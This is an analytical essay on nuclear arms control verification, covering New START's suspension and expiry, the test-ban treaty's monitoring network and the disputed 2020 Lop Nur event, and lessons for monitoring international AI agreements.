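In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START for the first time since the treaty took effect. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, though not withdrawing. The Russian foreign ministry said the circumstances in which Russia had signed had fundamentally changed because the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits and obstructing inspections.

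According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would resume participation in the treaty. No change to the inspection rules could have met these demands, whereas the American and Soviet experts who settled the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk in 1990 had only to rewrite procedures.

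Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches, but it stopped sending the treaty's data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In March 2023 it withheld its six-monthly data, and on 1 June it stopped sending most notifications and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. American officials said these steps were reversible and would encourage Russia to comply again, but Russia did not. The United States went on giving notice of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

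### What satellites could not replace

Satellites could still photograph silos, submarines, bomber bases and mobile-missile shelters, and both governments had years of inspection records to compare with the pictures. But neither government could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so even a small increase could put Russia over it.

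American confidence that Russia was within the treaty's limits declined gradually. In January 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. Two years later, the department could not certify that Russia was complying, according to its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). It still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for most of that year and might at times have gone slightly over it.

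The loss of notifications mattered as well as the loss of inspections. When a submarine goes into long-term maintenance and crews unload its missiles, the warheads on them no longer count as deployed. Russia used to report such changes, so American analysts could adjust their estimate. Without these reports or the six-monthly totals, the analysts had no declared figure to start from. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that restoring all these measures would not have removed every doubt. That is consistent with Oelrich's method, which shows that ten inspections would have little chance of finding a few extra warheads.

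The State Department also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. Satellites and past records were still enough to detect a militarily significant violation, which was the old standard for verification, but not to show whether Russia had 1,550 warheads or slightly more.

Russia probably lost less information than the United States did. In May 2023 the United States voluntarily published its totals, which included 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. Its 2025 report to Congress also listed the missiles the United States had eliminated the year before, but the State Department could give no such figures for Russia.

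### The position after February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits after it expired if the United States did the same, but the United States did not accept. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, President Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

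It is doubtful whether the United States ever made a matching promise. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no such "gentlemen's agreement" (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*, 2026).

Talks on a replacement had not begun by the autumn. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said in late September that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

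In mid-November the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These were statements of intent and included no limits or inspections.

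As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and neither side has a right to the other's data or to inspect its bases. New START's bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and on hiding missiles from them have lapsed, but the separate agreements on notice of launches and exercises did not expire with the treaty.

Gottemoeller, the former New START negotiator, warned a congressional committee that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles if the United States began expanding its own deployed force (Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Satellites are poorly suited to detecting such a build-up.

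### Which inspectors are easier to expel

New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", a clause quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Russia closed its bases to inspectors within a day without using this clause, and remained a party to the treaty. About ten months later, the United States closed its own bases to inspectors. When two rivals inspect each other, either can stop the inspections of its own sites at will, and the other then has little reason to keep admitting inspectors.

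Other countries have shut out international inspectors just as quickly. In December 2002 North Korea ordered IAEA inspectors to leave, and they were gone within days. The next month it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has almost the same withdrawal clause as New START, including the three months' notice. North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. Iraq stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors in 1998, although the Security Council had required it to admit them after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites.

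An international body made more difference after a country refused inspection. North Korea's refusal did not stop the IAEA from inspecting South Korea or Japan. Its board also reported North Korea to the Security Council, so the accusation did not come only from a rival. But the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

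Such pressure would have been much weaker against Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month.

An international inspectorate might still have removed one of Russia's complaints in 2022, because inspections could have been fair without Russian officials getting American visas. It could not have satisfied Putin's demands over Ukraine. The comparison with North Korea, Iraq and Iran is imperfect, since all three are much weaker than Russia and no international body has ever counted the warheads on American or Russian missiles. But those three governments shut inspectors out despite the risk of sanctions or war, and Russia would have risked less.

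## The test-ban treaty: an international sensor network with national judgement

In 1996 the nuclear powers accepted international monitoring of their own nuclear weapons work, but only to detect test explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus on the text in August 1996, mainly because India objected, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority the next month. The treaty provides for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, whose staff collect evidence and distribute it to governments, which decide what it means.

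### Why this treaty has an organisation

SALT and New START each had two main parties, both of which could afford satellites. The test ban is open to all states, most of which cannot detect a test on another continent. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives every party an "equal right of verification", whatever its technical or financial means. Tonga, which joined in the summer of 2026, could hardly exercise that right with its own instruments.

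Geography was another reason. A country could test almost anywhere, including at sea, and instruments detect small explosions best from fairly close, so a good network needs stations in many countries. Some of those countries would refuse to host an American or Russian listening post, but they may find it easier to accept a station that they own and that serves everyone.

The nuclear powers also risked little by sharing this kind of data. A seismometer hundreds of kilometres from a missile base reveals almost nothing about how to attack it, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security is mild here. They also kept their own detection systems. The French satellite plan of 1978 would have required them to hand over pictures from their most secret instruments.

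### From a station to a bulletin

The International Monitoring System (IMS), the network that the treaty created, will have 337 facilities when complete:

- 170 seismic stations, which record waves travelling through the ground. Fifty of them form the primary network, and the others help to refine the location and depth of an event.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the oceans.
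- 60 infrasound stations, which measure pressure waves in the air too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples.

The methods are much the same as those the Geneva experts chose in 1958, but many stations now run largely unattended. Host governments own and operate the stations, while the organisation sets the technical standards, pays most of the costs and authenticates the data so that a host cannot secretly alter them. Floyd (2026), the organisation's executive secretary, told the General Assembly in August that 308 facilities had been certified and were supplying about 36 gigabytes of data a day.

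The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the centre turns seismic records into a list of events. Software divides the average strength of a signal over a short period by the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set threshold. Some stations are arrays of seismometers, which can find weaker signals because random noise partly cancels when the records are added together. In theory, sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of seismometers, so 16 are four times as sensitive as one.

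The software then searches for a place and time that would explain detections at several stations. Its results form an automatic list of events, which analysts correct and add to before they issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest.

Member states receive both the bulletin and the raw data. The centre can mark events that look like ordinary earthquakes, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to the states. Governments with few experts can start from the bulletin, while others run national data centres that repeat the analysis and add data from their own sources. The US Air Force, for instance, runs a worldwide detection system that is older than the treaty.

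### The six North Korean tests

North Korea is the only country to have announced a nuclear test since 1998. According to APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific policy network, the IMS detected all of North Korea's declared tests. The magnitudes below are rounded from the organisation's figures. The yields are approximate ranges from published estimates, which differ mainly because the depth of the explosions and the properties of the rock are uncertain.

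| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Less than 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 6 to 16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10 to 25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 100 to 250 |

Detecting the first test was impressive for a network still under construction. Its designers had aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and this one was probably smaller. According to Floyd, the network can now detect explosions as small as about 500 tons, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

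Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material proves that the explosion was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. In 2013 a Japanese station detected it 55 days after the test. The network found no conclusive radioactive trace of the other four tests, perhaps because the rock may have sealed it in. This hardly mattered, because North Korea had announced the tests and nobody would bury thousands of tons of conventional explosives to fake one. The missing proof matters much more for a ten-ton blast, which could plausibly come from conventional explosives.

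North Korea was also an easy case because it wanted the world to know about its bomb and used a single test site that seismologists were already watching. Its tests are good evidence that a country cannot hide an ordinary nuclear test, but they show little about how well the network would detect a small test that a government was trying to hide.

### National intelligence and the vote on an inspection

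States can use their own intelligence as well as the shared network. Under Article IV of the treaty, "no State Party shall be precluded from using information obtained by national technical ...", provided that its use respects international law and other states' sovereignty. A state can base a request for an on-site inspection on IMS data, its own technical intelligence or both. China opposed this role for national intelligence during the negotiations, since it would favour the countries with the best satellites and sensors.

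The American and Soviet inspectors of the INF Treaty could choose a site without asking anyone's permission. Under the test ban, an Executive Council of 51 states has to approve each inspection:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the council and to the organisation's Director-General, who informs the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation. The accused has up to 72 hours to answer.
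2. The council decides within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 members must vote in favour. The accuser and the accused can take part in the discussion but not vote.
3. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across.
4. Within 25 days of the approval, they send the council a progress report. The inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. The inspectors need a separate majority vote before they can drill.
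5. The final report sets out what the inspectors did, what they found and how much access they had. It goes to all parties, and the council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

No state has a veto, a large change from the three-man council that the Soviet Union demanded in 1961. But an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so an accuser would need active support from countries that may prefer to stay out of a quarrel between great powers. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can also make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to ask for inspections.

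The staff and inspectors supply facts, but only the member states can decide that a violation has occurred. If they do, the strongest measures they can take are to suspend the violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective action or refer the matter to the United Nations.

### What works before the treaty is in force

This inspection procedure is not available yet because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification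 in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification.

A preparatory commission runs the network and the data centre in the meantime, and every signatory can use the data. There is no Executive Council, so nobody can order an inspection. States have no legal duty yet to answer another state's questions within 48 hours, which the treaty would require. The commission depends on its members' contributions, and *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

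The staff can at least practise inspections. In autumn 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, held a mock inspection in Namibia. Floyd told Kommersant that one group played the inspectors, another the inspected state and a third the countries that had requested the inspection. The organisers had planted evidence for the inspectors to find, but no nuclear material.

### The accusation against China

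On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In a television interview a few days later, he said that Russia and China were testing in secret, but he did not identify a particular test.

The first specific charge came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had tried to hide its testing by "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, so that less energy passes into the rock and the explosion looks smaller from a distance. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext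 for the United States to start testing again.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said that the explosion had taken place at 09:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of 2.75. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded it. The distance fits Makanchi, an IMS seismic array, so every signatory probably had access to the main public evidence. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, though in remarks quoted by the Star Tribune he more cautiously called it a "probable explosion". He argued that the signals looked like one charge, whereas mining companies usually fire a series.

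The CTBTO at first reported that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a fuller statement on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that the IMS had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-ton threshold, and Floyd said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Two events do not quite match Yeaw's single explosion. The organisation's published positions for them are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong. If the positions are right, the 50-kilometre limit would have prevented one inspection from covering both places.

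### What independent seismologists could establish

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, analysed the signal separately and, according to Liang, found compression waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern because they push outwards in all directions. But a small earthquake can look the same, especially when only one station recorded it well. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

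Kitov searched the IMS records for the region again with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with the known patterns of earlier events nearby. The official bulletin listed one event there from 21 to 23 June, while Kitov's software found 30. Most of them occurred during the working day, which suggests mining or other industry, though the alleged test also took place during working hours. Analysts have not reviewed these detections, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. But they show how much ordinary activity occurs below about magnitude 4.0, the level above which he estimates the bulletin is complete for this region.

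*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in satellite photographs that either supported or disproved the charge.

A rough calculation shows how small the event was. For an explosion in close contact with hard rock, seismologists often use a formula like

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A yield of 500 tons gives a magnitude of about 4.2. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tons, though the formula is less reliable for such small explosions.

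If the bomb was in a cavity, the true yield would have been larger than it appeared. A 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, estimated that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been roughly 100 to 200 tons. In a long tunnel, the factor of 5 to 10 that Kitov gives would put it at about 25 to 55 tons. By the autumn of 2026, American officials were alleging a 10-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If that was the actual yield, the cavity cannot have muffled it much.

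Hiding a larger test this way is difficult. According to Kitov, a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 200-ton explosion would need a radius of about 12 metres, making the cavity as wide as a seven-storey building is tall. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, and Chinese engineers could not be sure in advance how well a cavity would work.

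The United States claims that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear and that China muffled it. The public seismic evidence gives some support to the first claim but very little to the second, because a conventional explosion of the same size produces much the same waves. The United States itself relied on that similarity on 30 September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to study how to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled explosion. Any evidence that the event was nuclear or that China muffled it must come mostly from American intelligence, which other governments cannot check.

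### How much a small test would matter

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The nuclear powers understood this to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, even one that released less energy than the conventional explosives that set it off. Distant seismometers could not detect a test that small. At a UN event in October 2026, Yeaw argued that the monitoring system was therefore unfit to verify the ban. He also repeated a disputed American assessment from 2019 that Russia had carried out secret tests. The American mission's invitation to the event called the treaty "unverifiable".

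Yeaw is right that nobody can remotely verify a ban on all yields down to zero. But by the older standard of adequate verification, a violation matters only if it brings a military advantage. The National Academies study found that tests just above the threshold of a chain reaction would be useful for checking safety, correcting computer codes and validating some simple designs. Tests of up to 100 tons could also help a country develop unboosted low-yield weapons, which don't use hydrogen gas to increase their power. China had already carried out 45 tests by 1996, so a single 10-ton explosion would probably not have changed much.

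Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton are more worrying, because a country could use them to work on better implosion designs. Much of this range lies below the network's global threshold, and decoupling might hide more of it. DiNanno said China was preparing to test in this range. At a familiar site, the network can detect explosions well below 500 tons. Péczeli and Goodwin, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, suggested in a 2020 report that records of past explosions could help the system find new ones of only a few tons. But the Lop Nur case showed that finding a signal is easier than explaining it.

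### Shared data and the limits of a neutral network

No government has to trust the United States or Russia about an ordinary test, because each has the same records, and seismologists in other countries would soon contradict a false accusation or a false denial. The network settled little in the Chinese case, but it was still useful because it kept China from credibly claiming that the instruments had recorded nothing, and the United States from claiming that the international data proved its charge. In the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, other governments had no comparable evidence to consult.

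Very small tests are also the ones for which most countries still depend on the great powers. Only a few governments have the satellites, intercepted communications and spies that might reveal what happened in a tunnel. If the treaty were in force, they could request an inspection based on that intelligence, but they would have to persuade at least 30 other countries, perhaps without showing their best evidence. Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly, because half of the argon-37, a radioactive gas they would look for, decays every 35 days. Almost none would be left from an explosion in June 2020. Drilling might still reach solid debris if the inspectors knew where to drill.

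Some improvements would not require ratification. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada test site. If he is right, closer stations would cost little and reveal few secrets. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on detecting tests of any yield. The data centre could also use methods like Kitov's routinely, but it would then have to explain many more small mining blasts.

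The United States and China have also discussed dealing with the problem between themselves. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. CNN reported that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories, which Chinese officials denied. These visits could begin without the 44 ratifications or a vote by the Executive Council. But unless the two governments shared the results, other countries would again have to take their word for what the inspectors had seen.

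## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The main agreements differ most in who inspected and in how they ended.

| Agreement | Parties | Object limited | Who watched | Who inspected | Who judged | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, later most states | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each party | Nobody | Each party | In force |
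| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly all states | Spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA and national intelligence | IAEA | IAEA on safeguards, member states on the treaty | In force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile defences | Each party | Nobody | Each party | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers | Each party | Nobody | Each party | Expired in 1977 |
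| SALT II, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers and heavy bombers | Each party | Nobody | Each party | Never in force; United States abandoned its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union and its successors | Ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | Each party | Each party, until 2001 | Each party | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | United States, Soviet Union and its successors | Long-range missiles, bombers, warheads | Each party | Each party | Each party | Expired in 2009 |
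| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | 179 ratifications | All nuclear explosions | International network and each party | International team, once in force | Member states | Not in force, but the network operates |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Long-range missiles, bombers, warheads | Each party | Each party, until 2020 | Each party | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

In all six agreements that Washington and Moscow made on their own, each government judged the other's compliance. No public evidence suggests that any of the six ended because monitoring had missed a large secret force. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest monitoring systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and finds that they detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Both findings are limited to known cases, because successful cheating would not appear in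 the record.

### What a count of treaties can show

The same pattern appears in a larger set of treaties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They drew on a database of 128 agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 47.4 per cent of multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones.

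All ten clauses in the database that protect national technical means (NTM) of verification come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The database seems to omit at least one clause, since Article IV of the test-ban treaty also forbids parties to interfere with each other's NTM.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parties. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral staff's findings are harder to dismiss as political. This is plausible, but the counts cannot prove it. Most of the bilateral treaties involve the same two rivals, who had already failed to agree on an international inspectorate. The bilateral treaties also limited different things from the multilateral ones. The data leave out proposals that never became treaties, such as the Baruch Plan, so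 they cannot show whether an institution would have worked where the rivals rejected one.

The results also depend on how researchers code a treaty. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements from the same database on six features, including inspectors' access and independence. The ranking changes when a user weights the features differently.

### Six conditions

The individual cases say more about why the method worked, though there are few of them and the same two countries dominate.

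Mutual inspection was manageable because there were few parties. If every party inspects every other, n states need n(n − 1) inspection arrangements, which means 2 for two states, 20 for five and 1,190 for 35. The test-ban treaty could hardly have worked this way. The 35 states of the Stockholm Document accepted mutual inspections, but they carried out very few in 1987.

Each side also needed enough means of observation, though not identical ones, to satisfy itself that the other was complying. Under SALT I, each had its own satellites, so neither had to rely on the other's reports.

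The agreements limited large, countable objects, like the launchers in SALT II. An observer must also be able to distinguish a banned object from a permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Long-range missiles were easy to distinguish and had few other uses. In the 1970s, a missile silo looked nothing like a civilian launch centre. Agreements failed for almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has fewer uses, so states could accept close inspection without exposing much else.

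Slow production gave the other side time to detect cheating, decide what to do and respond. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still not operating six years after American analysts found it.

Each side had enough margin that minor cheating by the other was harmless. Under New START, exceeding the warhead limit by 1 per cent would have added about 15 warheads, too few to change the balance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that some agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a small lead could have brought a lasting victory, even minor cheating would have been dangerous.

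Finally, access had to be reciprocal, as it was at Votkinsk and Magna under the INF Treaty. Each side also had to judge that inspections would not weaken its security too much, and that judgement could change even if the weapons did not. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals objected to inspection more to hide bureaucratic incompetence than to protect military power.

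New START met all six conditions reasonably well, yet Russia suspended it over Ukraine. This supports Podvig and Woolf's view that whether parties settle disputes depends mainly on their commitment to arms control.

### Enforcement by the parties

Without a central authority, a government that suspected cheating could complain in private, publish the accusation, build up its own forces or withdraw.

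Private complaints through the Standing Consultative Commission worked well for ambiguous activities in the 1970s. But private talks could also allow a loose reading of a treaty. In the 2000s the only ICBM Russia was producing, the SS-27, carried a single warhead, and its older missiles with several warheads were wearing out. START I forbade adding warheads to an existing missile type and required a new type to be substantially different. In 2007 Russia tested an SS-27 with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24.

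Podvig and Woolf describe the two missiles as essentially identical and say the change let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States apparently decided not to treat this as a violation. In the treaty's commission, the two sides agreed to tell the RS-24 apart by paint on its launcher and a red box on its canister. The compromise kept the treaty working, and Russia stayed within the overall limits. But it also showed that a commission made up of the parties enforces only rules that both want enforced.

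Publicizing violations has a weaker record. The United States has published reports on Soviet and Russian compliance since 1984, and Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed them in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The 1985 report alleged nine violations. The 1990 report credited American firmness with "an encouraging change in the Soviet approach", although Gorbachev's wish for START I probably mattered more. Every report from 2014 to 2020 accused Russia over the 9M729 missile, but Russia went on to deploy several battalions of it.

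A government can also publish an unfounded suspicion. In the 1980s the reports questioned whether the Soviet Union was complying with a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to Ford, joint experiments later showed that it had not been cheating.

A matching build-up can cancel the advantage from cheating, but it does not correct the violation. When the United States exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986, the Soviet Union did not dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in response. The ability to respond was probably more useful than the response itself, because it reduced what a country could gain by cheating.

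Withdrawal was the least effective remedy. It freed the United States from the INF Treaty but left Russia with the 9M729 and no limit on building more. Refusing to conclude the next agreement worked better. The Soviet Union offered to freeze construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar or change its orientation, but the United States insisted on demolition before it would conclude START I. It also helped that both sides understood the basic facts about the radar, whereas they never agreed on the facts about the 9M729.

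*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that Moscow rarely suffers much for its violations. This fits the 9M729 missile better than Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union had to tear down an enormous radar. Dodge wants Congress to require each administration to set out a treaty's likely violations and concrete consequences for them. This might shorten the delay between detecting a violation and responding to it, although Dodge accepts that it could not bind later governments.

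### Whether the treaties limited anything that mattered

A treaty that forbids only what nobody plans to do will have an excellent compliance record. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishment. In a simplified version of their argument, punishment lasting n periods deters cheating if

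G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is the immediate gain from cheating, L is the loss in each period of punishment, and δ reduces the weight of later losses. With δ at 0.95, the value in their example, two periods of punishment deter gains up to about 1.9 times L. Even permanent punishment deters gains only up to 19 times L.

The SALT agreements were shallow by this measure. The Interim Agreement froze the number of American ICBM launchers when the United States was building none. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments had also largely lost faith in missile defences before they signed the ABM Treaty. The strategist Colin Gray used this kind of evidence to argue that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", as Bauer summarises his paradox in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional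 Arms*.

The INF Treaty and START I are harder to dismiss, since the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START I cut the warheads on long-range forces by nearly half. Critics argue that relations had already improved, so Soviet plans from before Gorbachev are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They are probably right that the treaties did not make a hostile government give up weapons it badly wanted, but the treaties let two governments that wanted deep cuts and still distrusted each other check that the cuts took place.

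Governments' willingness to limit a weapon also depended on whether they could monitor it. Coe and Vaynman show that this is why the great powers between the wars limited battleships, which were important to them, but not aircraft or armies. The parties also did not have to share one aim. *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* argues that the ABM Treaty served disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time.

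Russia's record in this century is the best reply to the objection. Ford, a critic of Russian compliance, found in 2020 that Russia had consistently complied with START I, New START and a short 2002 agreement on long-range warheads. During the same years it was developing the 9M729 in violation of the INF Treaty. Inspectors were still checking Russia's long-range missiles, but the INF inspections had ended in 2001. In its last New START declaration, Russia reported one warhead fewer than the limit, which suggests the limit at least shaped its plans. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty since at least 2004, and the old inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729.

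There is much less evidence about limits that a government badly wants to exceed, and the Washington Naval Treaty is not encouraging. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. Foreign observers could count ships much more easily than they could weigh them, and the United States apparently missed most of Japan's violations.

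### A checklist for another technology

For a technology, a good answer to one of these questions can make up for a bad answer to another. The INF Treaty's missiles were easy to hide, for example, but inspectors overcame much of that difficulty.

1. Would a limit be worth having if only two or a few states joined?
2. Can each party detect the limited activity with its own instruments, without relying on the other's reports?
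3. Is there an object large enough to find and count, and can an observer tell it apart from what the agreement allows?
4. Would a cheat need longer to build a useful capability than the other side would need to detect it, decide and respond?
5. How much could one side hide before the balance of power changed, and could monitoring detect that amount?
6. Could each side give the other similar access without exposing secrets more valuable than the agreement?
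7. If one side found a violation, what could it do to remove the advantage, and would its government be willing to do it?
8. Would both governments still want the limit if their relations worsened or one of them pulled ahead?

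## What rival AI powers could see of each other from outside

The nearest equivalent of a missile silo in an AI agreement would be a data centre, a building full of specialised chips that uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Governments could limit the total computing power each country owns, the size of a single training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model), or particular uses of AI, such as military ones. Total computing power is the easiest to observe from abroad because it requires buildings and electricity. A training run leaves little trace of its own outside the data centre, and most uses leave none.

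*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five national means of finding an unauthorised data centre: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. All of them work better on large sites than on small ones.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

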